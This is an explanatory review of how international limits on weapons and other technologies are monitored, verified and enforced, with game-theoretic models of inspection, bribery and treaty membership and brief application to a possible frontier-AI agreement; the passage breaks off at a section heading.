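# Enforcing International Limits on Technology: Inspection Costs, Corruption and the Incentive to Cheat

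## What it takes to police an international limit on a technology

A technology limit is an international rule that bans or caps the development, production, possession or use of a technology. States have agreed on such limits for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and for the gases that thin the ozone layer, and some researchers now propose one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems. Policing a limit requires collecting information on what each party is doing (monitoring), judging from it whether the party is keeping its obligations (verification), and imposing consequences for violations (enforcement). Different bodies, with different budgets, do these jobs, and a limit can fail at any of them.

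*Compliance and Enforcement*, a course text on arms control (Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, 2025), notes that states mostly keep their agreements even where enforcement is weak. They do so partly from self-interest and partly because they care about their reputation and want others to reciprocate. Policing matters for the rarer case in which a party sees a real gain in cheating. It also matters to the other parties, who want to know that they are not the only ones keeping the rule.

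### The main agreements

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, except for five recognised nuclear powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a separate body founded in 1957, checks that the other members' nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks are called safeguards.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member and has its own inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons just as broadly but has no inspectors, only a support unit with five core staff. While a member, the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme that stayed secret until defectors revealed it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

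The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone, and a fund financed by richer members helps poorer ones pay for the switch.

Export controls can restrict a technology even when the buyer has not agreed to the limit. A supplier government makes its firms get a licence before they sell sensitive goods abroad, and groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate these national rules. Some states outside these groups see them as arbitrary suppliers' cartels, according to *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a comparison of weapons treaties for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

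### One violation, from decision to penalty

Suppose a country belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and has a fair-sized chemical industry. One of its pesticide plants begins to make an ingredient for nerve agent and leaves it out of its production reports. Much of chemistry is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, so the plant looks the same as it did the year before.

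When tonnes of a chemical go missing, the right remedy depends on who decided to divert them. The government may have ordered it because the defence ministry wants a small secret stock. The firm may have acted alone, for a foreign customer who pays well, and the government would stop the work if it knew. Or the licensing office would have caught the firm, but an official there took bribes to ignore the violation. These cases look the same from abroad. The threat of prison can deter a manager or a corrupt official, but it does little to deter a government that ordered the work and also controls the prosecutors. Only other states can penalise that government.

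*Article VII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each member state to forbid people and firms on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids the state to do, to back the ban with criminal law, and to set up a National Authority as the contact point for the OPCW. Members must also regulate and oversee work with toxic chemicals throughout their territory, according to *National Implementation Measures* by VERTIC, a London organisation that helps states with such laws. This involves licences, data from industry, site visits and occasional prosecutions. The national treasury pays for most of it, and firms handle the paperwork. Revill and colleagues report that governments have underestimated these costs in the past.

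So the National Authority, a domestic body, has the first chance of catching the pesticide plant. Its success depends on state capacity, a government's ability to make its rules effective through staff, money, law and honest officials. A competent National Authority may well be enough to catch a firm that is cheating alone, but if the defence ministry is behind the cheating, the Authority is probably helping to fill in the false returns.

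Member states fund international inspectors chiefly through assessed contributions, the share of the budget that each state has to pay. OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) takes these shares from the United Nations scale, adjusted for differences in membership. Members also reimburse the OPCW for certain verification work on their own territory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. According to a United States regulation, the NRC's *§ 75.46 Expenses*, the IAEA will repay an operator for extraordinary expenses if the Agency asked for the work and agreed to the cost beforehand. The operator still bears the everyday inconvenience of hosting inspectors.

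The detection probability, the chance that a given violation comes to light, depends heavily on where the work happens. In a declared plant, the books and samples may not match. If the government moves production to a building it has never declared, the programme is clandestine, and routine inspectors have no reason to visit. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written by a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, says that finding hidden nuclear sites usually takes intelligence capabilities, which the Agency does not have. The paper counts eight cases of non-compliance that reached the Agency's governing board. None of the eight states had in force the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that gives inspectors wider access.

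Inspectors sometimes find evidence of cheating first. In 1992, the IAEA found inconsistencies in North Korea's initial report that pointed to undeclared plutonium. But Revill and colleagues conclude that outsiders detected most of the significant nuclear cases, and that serious allegations under the chemical and biological weapons treaties have come mainly from other member states. Satellites are less helpful for detecting chemical and biological weapons programs because a weapons plant can look like ordinary industry.

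The treaties also contain stronger tools, which governments have rarely used. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of another member at short notice, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. As of 2019, no member had demanded one. The IAEA had called for a "special inspection" only twice. Romania requested one of them itself, and North Korea refused the other. Much of the work of detecting violations therefore falls to the intelligence services of a few wealthy states, which pay for it themselves and choose what to share.

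If one of those services spots the hidden building and tells the others, somebody has to judge whether it is a breach. The nuclear system has the most developed procedure for this. Inspectors begin with a "discrepancy", such as plant records that differ from what they saw. If it involves a significant quantity of material (for plutonium, 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might need), they treat it as a possible "anomaly" and tell the Director General. The state gets a chance to explain, and if its explanation is unsatisfactory, the matter can go to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states.

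The IAEA's statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) describes a much slower process. Governments decide whether to call the conduct a breach, and because they dislike sending a fellow member to the Security Council, they tend to ask for more verification and another report. Member states have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, which would hear the case of the pesticide plant, is also made up of governments. A government that votes against the accused mostly loses goodwill, rather than money, with the accused and the accused's friends. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), a study of 33 arms control treaties, adds that challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs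 the suspect.

Iran's case shows how slow enforcement can be. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the Agency had spent years investigating. Reporting Iran to the UN Security Council for that breach required a second resolution, which the Board passed only on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). In those fifteen months Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. The Agency could no longer verify a stock that it had put at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

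Such delay matters because a violator may attempt breakout, a rapid move from permitted activity to a decisive prohibited capability. Every violation has a response window, the time between its start and when a response no longer helps. A violator can win if the other parties are still discussing the violation when that window closes.

The last step is punishing violators, and the inspectorates have little power to do it. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the member states can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures, and bring grave cases to the United Nations. The IAEA's Board can cut off technical assistance. Severe penalties have to come from the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force, or from states acting on their own.

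States that impose sanctions take customers away from their own exporters, and their customs officers and banks have to apply the restrictions. When the Security Council's earlier restrictions on Iran came back into force in 2025, four governments reminded the IAEA's Board that every UN member had a duty to carry them out (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2025). That duty applies even to countries with no quarrel with Iran. Broad sanctions can also hurt the wrong people. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues say the sanctions on Iraq after 1990 led to a humanitarian catastrophe, which pushed governments towards narrower measures against individuals and particular industries.

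If the firm in the imaginary case was cheating alone, a tip from abroad may be enough for its government to send the directors to prison. If the defence ministry ordered the work and has an ally on the Security Council, the country might lose its vote at the OPCW and a few states might stop selling it chemicals, but the ministry would keep its nerve agent.

### Cheating must not pay, and policing must be worth its price

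In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter violators unless they also expect the consequences to outweigh the gain. The first condition for a working limit is therefore that cheating must leave the violator worse off. Whether it does depends on what the violator would gain from the secret programme, how likely others are to find it in time, how likely they are then to act, and how much their action would hurt. Even near-certain detection achieves little if the violator is confident that nobody will respond.

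Undoing the damage from a violation is not enough to deter cheating. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, revisits Iklé's distinction between measures that restore the military balance to what it was before the agreement and measures that leave the cheat worse off. If the injured states only restore the balance, the violator gains if undetected and loses nothing if caught, which Iklé described as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, states have to show in advance that they would accept higher defence spending and the risk of a renewed arms race, which Iklé called a double sacrifice.

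The second condition is that the policing needed to keep cheating unprofitable must not burden members more than the agreement benefits them. If it does, states will stay out, leave, or let the policing lapse while the treaty remains in force. Participation, the decision to join and remain, is separate from compliance. A very strict regime can achieve high compliance by driving away the states it most needs.

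Inspectors who can see enough to catch a cheat can also see trade secrets and military sites, and this exposure is often a bigger drawback than the money inspections cost. The United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of worries about proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. Members also vary widely in how much they benefit from a limit. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and that East Asian states showed as little interest in Iraq. The members as a whole can gain far more from an agreement than they give up to police it, yet no single member may be willing to punish a violator.

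The two conditions are in tension, because more searching inspections and harsher penalties make cheating less attractive but membership more burdensome. Both conditions can be met when violations are easy to see or the limit is very valuable to its members. For a technology that is easy to hide and offers a huge gain to whoever breaks the rule, there may be no level of policing that meets both.

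### Why no world police force closes the gap

International law treats states as legal equals, none of which may sit in judgment on another. This stands in the way of an international body with the power to search, judge and punish, which would seem to solve much of the enforcement problem. The Security Council comes closest to an exception, since it can bind every UN member. But each of its five permanent members can veto its decisions, and Revill and colleagues find that political division has often kept it from enforcing weapons treaties, above all when the accused is one of the five or a close ally. For example, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges because of its chemical weapons, while tougher action stalled in the Security Council, where Russia backed the Syrian government.

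Better drafting could not remove the veto, because a force able to coerce the strongest states would need those states to pay for it and submit to it. Weaker states would worry about who gave it orders. Each government also has some reason to leave the expense of punishment to another, since a well-kept limit benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to uphold it.

Sometimes a powerful state enforces a limit by itself. If it answers to nobody, it can punish a state that is complying. Before the 2003 war, the United States relied on its own assessment of Iraq's nuclear programme instead of the IAEA's, and the weapons it went to war over turned out not to exist. After a mistake like this, other governments have less reason to believe the next accusation, even a true one.

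### What each kind of evidence can contribute

No one can directly test how much policing a technology limit needs, so the evidence has to come from several kinds of research. Formal models can show how often an inspector must check, or when a bribe becomes worth offering, but researchers must first specify the gain from cheating and the size of the penalty. Experiments show how people respond to audits, fines and bribes. Because the subjects are individuals, the results apply more to firms and corrupt officials than to a government that cheats as a matter of policy.

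Statistical studies compare many states and treaties at once. Their main weakness is that states choose which treaties to sign. A high rate of compliance may mean that a treaty works, or that it has little depth, meaning that it requires little beyond what its members would have done anyway. Budgets show what inspection costs, but not how much cheating it prevents. Case histories describe in detail how governments and firms hid their work and what happened once others found out, but they cannot cover programmes that stayed secret.

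The policing of AI chip exports is the closest existing trial with the hardware that an AI agreement would have to track. It tests whether suppliers can keep chips from buyers who don't accept the restrictions, rather than whether members of an agreement can be held to their promises. Projections for an AI agreement address the second problem, but they have to take their detection rates and costs from the other entries on this list.

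## Models of inspection: how much checking deters a cheat, and when inspectors can be bought

Formal models quantify the requirement that cheating must leave the violator worse off. Most belong to a branch of game theory known as inspection games, in which an inspector with a limited number of visits faces a party that would gain by breaking a rule and plans its violation with the inspector in mind. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field from arms control problems in the 1960s to auditing and environmental surveillance.

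### The deterrence condition

Suppose a violation is worth g to the violator if nobody detects it. If others do detect it, the violator gets nothing from it and suffers a penalty worth f. With a detection probability of p, cheating brings (1 − p)g − pf on average, while honest behaviour brings zero. Cheating therefore does not pay as long as

p ≥ g / (g + f).

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) uses the same test: inspections deter if the expected gain from illegal behaviour is smaller than the gain from legal behaviour.

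If the gain from undetected cheating (g) is 10 and the penalty for being caught (f) is 40, the probability of detection (p) must be at least 10/50, or 0.2, to deter cheating. Inspectors can then miss four violations in five and a cheat still has no expected gain, because the penalty is four times the gain. If the gain rises to 100 and the penalty stays at 40, the threshold rises to 100/140, or about 0.71. Keeping the threshold at 0.2 would require a tenfold increase in the penalty, to 400.

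The number of visits needed depends on how likely each one is to find a violation. Suppose each visit has a 50% chance of finding a violation, regardless of what earlier visits missed. One visit then gives a detection probability of 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875. For the prize of 10, inspectors need to visit a site only 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. For the prize of 100, they need two visits, or five times as many on average. A prize of 1,000 would take five visits.

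The calculation fails if every visit misses the same violations. If inspectors find only half of violations because the other half happen in buildings they never enter, more visits to the declared plant leave p at 0.5. With a prize of 100, the only remedies are a penalty of at least 100 or some way of finding the other buildings.

A recent proposal for enforcing the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, shows how many inspector spacecraft a given chance of detection can require. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, Huber (2026) worked out how to check 7,852 Starlink satellites for a hidden warhead by firing a photon beam at each one and looking for neutrons. In one design, 69 inspector spacecraft would have a 90% chance of finding a single warhead within five years. Seventeen could check a random tenth of the satellites and would have a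 37% chance of finding at least one warhead if the violator had hidden five. By the inequality above, the smaller fleet would deter that violator only if the penalty were at least 1.7 times the gain. If the violator hid just one warhead, the chance of detection would fall to about 9%, and the penalty would have to be ten times the gain.

### When both sides choose at once

The inequality assumes that the detection probability is fixed, like the chance of rain. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because police, unlike the weather, react to what drivers do. If nobody speeds, the police prefer to be elsewhere. Once they leave, drivers speed, which brings the police back, and the cycle repeats.

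This game has no stable pair of fixed choices. In its only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. If a visit always finds the violation, the inspection rate that makes a violator indifferent is again g/(g + f), or 0.2 in the first example. The cheating rate must make the inspector indifferent, so it depends only on the inspector's own gains and losses. Suppose that, compared with staying at home, a needless visit leaves the inspector 1 worse off and a visit to a cheat leaves the inspector 9 better off. The cheating rate is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

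If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, the inspection rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1, because half as many visits now deter violators equally well, and cheating stays at 10%. If the inspector loses 3 instead of 1 on a needless visit, cheating rises to 3/12, or 25%, whatever the penalty.

Tsebelis applied the argument to regulated industries and to international sanctions. If the target would lose more from a sanction than it gains from the violation, a bigger sanction does not change how often it violates. If it would lose less, it violates all the time and nobody imposes the sanction. Reducing violations therefore requires changing the monitoring agency's payoffs, for example by making visits cheaper. As indirect evidence, Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, since an inconclusive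 literature fits many theories.

Critics soon challenged the model's set-up. In *Crime and Punishment*, a published exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco wanted a repeated game and Ordeshook thought two players were too few. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. Even when both sides move at the same time, they found, it holds only for all-or-nothing choices and small changes in payoffs. For instance, a reward for compliance larger than g would end the cheating.

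Real violators also choose how much to cheat. *Optimal cheating and inspection strategies under a chemical weapons treaty* models a plant where a larger violation gains more but is easier to find. A violator facing this tradeoff may respond to a stiffer penalty by making less of the banned chemical.

The effect of a fine also depends on who collects it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) analyses a game in which the inspector keeps the fine, so a higher fine makes visits more worthwhile and the cheating rate falls. The IAEA and the OPCW receive no income from fines, so they are closer to Tsebelis's case.

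### Publishing the inspection rate

For treaties, the most important of these objections concerns who moves first. Suppose the inspector announces in advance that a lottery will pick sites for inspection and that each site has a 0.21 chance of a visit, but keeps the dates secret. A potential violator with a prize of 10 and a penalty of 40 now expects 7.9 − 8.4 = −0.5 from cheating, so it stays honest. The inspector makes almost exactly as many visits as in the simultaneous game, where one party in ten cheated. Higher penalties also become useful again, because they reduce the number of visits the inspector has to promise.

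Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Michael Maschler described it in the 1960s, and von Stengel extended it to violators who may cheat several times in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016). It works because both sides prefer honest behaviour to a caught violation, which the inspector regards as a failure of the regime. Many older models are zero-sum, meaning the inspector gains whatever the violator loses, so a caught violation counts as a win for the inspector. Avenhaus and Canty question that assumption in *Inspector Leadership* (2009).

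Tsebelis had considered an inspector who moves first and thought the original equations would still hold, because the police will want to cut their patrols once the public stops violating. An inspector would indeed be tempted to cut back, and the dispute is over whether anything can prevent it.

A treaty can, to some extent, commit inspectors to a plan in advance. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) note in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that several international safeguards systems already tell the inspected party their procedures in advance. The IAEA works under agreements with a fixed inspection budget, so it cannot easily skip visits to save money. But its members vote on that budget, and after enough years of clean reports they start to see the visits as a waste.

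An inspector with no binding rule might still build a reputation for checking. In repeated games, this works well for a patient inspector who meets a series of short-lived opponents, but much less well against one patient opponent who will be around as long as the inspector. Most governments are opponents of the second kind.

### A few visits over many periods

A promised inspection rate is also hard to keep if the inspector can run out of visits. In 1962 Melvin Dresher modelled an inspector with a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspected party may violate once and can count the visits as they happen. The inspector catches the violation only by visiting in the same period.

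Von Stengel solves the smallest case, with two periods and one visit, where a violator gains 1 by cheating undetected and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector visits in the first period, the violator can cheat safely in the second. The inspector does best to visit in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the visit for the second. Cheating in the first period then brings the violator 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting also brings 1/3, because that is the chance that the inspector has already used the visit and the violation is safe. The violator also cheats in the first period with probability 1/3.

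So the violator comes out ahead. This also happens over longer periods. For example, under von Stengel's formula, a violator with twelve monthly opportunities comes out ahead when the penalty is four times the prize.

| Visits available in the year | Violator's average payoff, as a share of the undetected gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.8% |

The inspected party's payoff from cheating falls quickly as the inspector gets more visits, but it reaches zero only when there is a visit for every month. Even if the inspector announces the lottery in advance, as in von Stengel's leadership game, the inspected party behaves while the inspector has visits left and cheats as soon as they are gone.

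Dropping the fixed quota solves this problem. If the inspector makes a new random draw each month, with a probability of a visit just over 0.2, cheating never pays. This averages about 2.4 visits a year, fewer than the three-visit quota that left the violator with 22% of the gain. Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, compare the two arrangements and conclude that a fixed number of visits has no deterrent effect in their model, while fixing only the expected number may cost more. The budget must cover years with more visits than average, and in this example about one year in fourteen would have five or more.

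### False alarms

Inspectors can also accuse the innocent. A careless ledger or a contaminated sample may look just like a violation. Let a be the chance of a false alarm against an honest party, and h the harm it does to that party. Honest behaviour then brings −ah instead of zero, and the condition for deterrence becomes

p ≥ (g + ah) / (g + f).

Avenhaus and Okada derive a condition of this form. With the original prize and penalty, a harm of 20 and a false alarm rate of 10%, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.24, because people have less reason to stay honest if they might be punished anyway.

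That is a modest change, and I would expect the larger problem to be what false alarms do to everyone's trust in true ones.

Violations are rare, so even a careful inspectorate will raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 10 plants out of 1,000 are cheating, and inspectors flag 90% of the cheats and 5% of the honest plants. They will raise 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones. A guilty government can then point out, correctly, that most such accusations are wrong. This supports the IAEA's practice of asking for an explanation before making an accusation, although asking takes time.

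Whether an inspector can take that time depends on how much harm delay does. Avenhaus and Okada argue that if it does none, the inspector need not raise an alarm until the last stage, because the evidence keeps improving. If delay does do harm, they judge a procedure by the average wait for an alarm, which should be short when the party is cheating and long when it is honest.

### Detection in time

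The IAEA says it aims for "timely detection" of diverted nuclear material and to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, point out that "timely" and "early" lead to different models.

Detection is timely if it comes before a deadline, which the IAEA sets by how long it would take to turn a material into bomb parts. The deadlines range from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. Krieger and Avenhaus count an inspection that comes too late as no detection at all, so p has to be the chance of detection before the deadline. If a visit always finds the violation, the threshold of 0.2 can be met under a one-year deadline with one visit every five years on average. Under a seven-day deadline, inspectors need a 0.2 chance of a visit every week, or about ten visits a year. For the prize of 100, they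 would need about 37 visits a year under the seven-day deadline.

Early detection matters for violations that earn more the longer they continue, such as illegal production for sale. Avenhaus and Krieger solve a case that fits a year of four quarters, with a stocktaking at the end that always reveals a violation. Without any other visit, a violator who starts in January has four quarters of profit. Adding one visit after the first, second or third quarter, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, reduces the violator's expected time before detection to at most 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months. Cheating stops paying once the penalty exceeds the profit from those months. A visit always held at mid-year would limit the violator to six months, so in this case most of the benefit comes from the visit itself, and making its timing unpredictable adds little.

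The inspector can choose the date in this way without knowing what the violator stands to gain, but needs to know that to judge whether one visit is enough.

### When the inspector takes the bribe

All these models assume that inspectors report what they find. Gary Becker and George Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked what it would take to keep them honest. Suppose an inspector's job is worth w over the rest of a career, and the next best job is worth v. A violator offers a bribe B, and there is a chance q that the bribe comes to light, in which case the inspector loses both the money and the job. The inspector does better to refuse if

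q(w − v) ≥ (1 − q)B.

To deter an inspector from taking a bribe of 100,000 when the chance of exposure is 10%, the job has to be worth 900,000 more than the alternative. If the chance of exposure is 50%, a premium of 100,000 is enough. Spread over ten years, the larger premium comes to 90,000 a year for every inspector, including those whom nobody tries to bribe. It will often be cheaper to raise the chance of exposure, for instance by sending inspectors in pairs or giving half of each sample to a second laboratory. Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the premium by charging recruits an entrance fee, which they would earn back through their salary and a pension that they forfeit for misconduct, but few recruits could pay 900,000 up front.

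The size of the bribe depends partly on the penalty. Once an inspector has found the violation, a violator who would otherwise lose a prize of 10 and face a penalty of 40 would pay up to 50 for the inspector's silence. With a penalty of 90, the limit is 100. Heavy penalties reduce the number of inspections needed to deter cheating, but they also increase the bribe a violator would pay.

Inspections still deter some cheating when inspectors take bribes, because the violator has to pay the bribe. If the inspector and the violator agree on a bribe of 25, halfway between nothing and the most the violator would pay, the violator keeps the prize of 10 and ends up at −15 instead of −40. The detection probability needed to deter cheating therefore doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4.

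Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, add that finding violations takes effort. In their model an inspector monitors a polluting factory, and the hope of a bribe is one reason to look hard. A somewhat higher penalty for taking bribes may then lead the inspector to demand a larger bribe rather than stop taking them. But they conclude that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that governments should set pay and penalties to eliminate it. Governments could reward inspectors for each violation they report, but an inspector could then threaten an honest factory with a false report, and the factory might pay to avoid it. A later section describes field tests of auditors that give some idea of how such changes work in practice.

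### When the violator is a state

These models fit a firm that breaks its government's rules fairly well, but they fit a government that breaks a treaty badly, partly because other governments may never impose the penalty. If there is only an even chance that they will, a penalty of 40 has an expected value of 20, and the threshold for a prize of 10 rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Models of treaty membership address the losses that states incur by punishing others.

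The condition also assumes that a detected violation yields nothing. A court can confiscate a firm's profits, but a state that has already built a weapon may well keep it after being caught. If it keeps the whole gain, cheating brings g − pf, and p has to be at least g/f. For a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, that is 0.25, only slightly higher than before. For a gain of 100 and the same penalty, it is 2.5. No probability can exceed 1, so inspection can't deter the violation unless inspectors would find the programme before it produced anything worth keeping.

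Paying inspectors more, as Becker and Stigler propose, can backfire when the government itself is cheating. A national inspector who reports the violation risks dismissal, so a higher salary is a reason to stay silent. International inspectors don't work for the inspected state, but it may not need to bribe them if it can deny them access.

Equilibrium cheating rates are also less informative for states than for drivers. Police can tolerate 10% of drivers speeding, but if one successful breakout would be decisive, the whole agreement fails when 10% of the states capable of breakout cheat.

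Finally, states differ in how much they would gain from cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that a target detection probability can stand in for the incentives of a single state, but not for those of several states whose incentives differ. They recall that IAEA administrators tried to use one anyway, and that the statistician Carl Bennett remarked, "They are looking for a technical solution of a political problem." A uniform rate of 0.2 would deter states with a prize of 10 but not those with a prize of 100, while a uniform rate of 0.71 would send most of the visits to states that needed far fewer. Inspectors could set a different rate for each state, but they would then have to estimate how much each one wants to cheat and defend those estimates to the governments that pay them.

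## Models of joining: when enforcement costs money or gives away secrets

A government can avoid a treaty's inspections by not joining, whereas a firm cannot opt out of its country's laws. Economists who model treaties therefore have to explain both why a state would join and why it would comply. Most of their models concern pollution, where a country benefits from other countries' cuts even if it makes none itself. These models apply to a technology limit to the extent that countries outside the treaty also benefit from its members' restraint.

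### How many countries join

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997) studies self-enforcing agreements, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Suppose N identical countries each decide whether to show restraint. Restraint costs a country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. No country will show restraint alone, because b is less than c, but they would all be better off if they all did, because Nb is more than c.

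If s countries join, each member gets bs − c and each outsider gets bs. Members will continue only if bs is at least c, and the stable membership is the smallest s that meets this condition.

If b = 1 and c = 4.2, five members each gain 5 − 4.2 = 0.8. If one of them leaves, the other four would each get 4 − 4.2 = −0.2 by carrying on, so they stop, and the country that left gets 0 instead of 0.8. With six members, a country can leave knowing that the other five will carry on, which raises its payoff from 1.8 to 5. The agreement therefore ends up with five members.

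In a world of 20 such countries, five members produce a total gain of 79, a quarter of the 316 that full cooperation would bring. If restraint cost 19.2 instead of 4.2, all 20 countries would join, because the agreement would collapse if any one of them stayed out. But the total gain would be only 16. Barrett concludes that nearly universal agreements can sustain themselves only when there is little to gain from them.

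The model also covers the losses states incur by punishing others. In a repeated version, a country that has defected makes amends by showing restraint alone for one round while the others do as they like. The others each get 1 in that round. Forgiving the defector and resuming cooperation at once would instead give them each 0.8 in a five-country agreement and 1.8 in a six-country one. The other members will therefore carry out the punishment in a five-country agreement but would rather forgive in a six-country one, and a country considering defection can predict this.

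### Whether compliance comes free

Barrett argues that once a treaty deters free-riding, "compliance enforcement comes free of charge". The most harm a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left. If the others' threat to stop cooperating keeps it from leaving, the same threat should keep it from cheating. On this view, participation is the binding constraint.

McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, object that this works only if the other members can see the violation. They notice when a country leaves, but if it stays in the agreement and cheats secretly, they keep complying. In the five-member example, the cheat saves 4.2 and loses the 1 it would have gained from its own restraint, for a net gain of 3.2. McEvoy and Stranlund note that members do break such treaties. The convention on trade in endangered species,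 for instance, has been violated hundreds of times every year.

A decade after his first paper, Barrett (2008) wrote in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. One of his examples was Canada, which had ratified the Kyoto Protocol's limits on greenhouse gases. In 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target, and its government had given up on meeting it. Canada did this openly, so hidden cheating cannot explain it. The case fits Barrett's original argument better. Kyoto had no means of deterring countries from staying out, whereas the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members. If a treaty's members cannot penalize a country for leaving, they have little to threaten a violator with.

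For some technologies, getting states to comply may be harder than getting them to join. Pollution cuts add up, so a state outside an agreement can still benefit from the cuts that others make. A ban on a decisive weapon may be worth little to anyone if one state capable of building it refuses to sign. In that case, each capable state knows that the agreement would fail without it, so it can't free-ride on the others. But a state that joins and cheats in secret could gain far more than a secret polluter, because it alone would have the weapon.

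### Paying for an enforcer

McEvoy and Stranlund's own model adds an independent enforcer, which the members pay for. Each member contributes x. A unit of money buys α audits, so s members buy αsx audits between them and each faces an audit with probability αx. An audit always finds a violation, and the violator pays a fine of f. Since a secret cheat gains c − b, cheating stops paying when the expected fine, αxf, is at least that large:

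x ≥ (c − b) / (αf).

This is the inspection models' deterrence condition for a violator that keeps its gain when caught. Here enforcement also affects who joins, because membership now costs c + x. The stable membership is therefore the smallest s for which bs is at least c + x.

Suppose b = 1 and c = 4.2 as before, a unit of money buys a tenth of an audit (α = 0.1), and the fine is 10. Each member must then pay 3.2, which buys a 32% chance of an audit. This raises the full cost of membership from 4.2 to 7.4 and the stable number of members from five to eight. If only seven countries have the technology, no agreement forms, although five of them would have joined one if violations had been obvious.

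| Enforcement | Fee per member | Stable membership |
|---|---|---|
| Violations visible to everyone | 0 | 5 |
| Fine of 10 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Fine of 20 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Fine of 10, audits cost twice as much | 6.4 | 11 |
| Fine of 10, audits sometimes wrong | 5.3 | 10 |

In the last row, an audit clears 30% of cheats and convicts 10% of honest members. Both kinds of error weaken deterrence, so the fee becomes (c − b) / (αf(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)), where ρ₁ is the rate of false alarms and ρ₂ the rate of missed violations. If the two rates total 1 or more, no fee is enough, because an honest member is then at least as likely as a cheat to fail an audit. McEvoy and Stranlund's membership condition omits the fines wrongly charged to honest members. In this example those fines average about 0.5 per member, and including them would raise the stable membership from ten to eleven unless the enforcer refunded them.

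They also find that costly enforcement can make the world better off overall. With 20 countries and a fine of 10, eight members produce a total gain of 101 after paying the enforcer, compared with 79 for five members who need no enforcer. In general, costly enforcement raises the total gain when the number of countries, N, is greater than (2c + x)/b, which is 11.6 here. Because countries come in whole numbers, the actual threshold is 13. With eight to twelve countries, the agreement still forms but produces less than it would if enforcement were free.

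All of the extra gain goes to the outsiders, who get 8 each instead of 5, while a member's gain falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The result also requires exactly the right number of countries to sign. McEvoy and Stranlund acknowledge that a larger group is harder to coordinate, and that countries may refuse to sign a treaty that benefits free-riders so much more than its members.

A more serious weakness is the model's assumption that a violator will pay the fine. A member who pays it loses 10, while one who quits instead brings down the agreement and loses 0.6 a round, so it would take 17 rounds of membership to make up for the fine. The model's enforcer is based on Kyoto's compliance committee, which could cut a violator's emissions quota for the next period, a penalty that a country can escape by leaving. Members would pay only a smaller fine, which would require more audits, a higher fee and more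 members.

### When inspectors see too much

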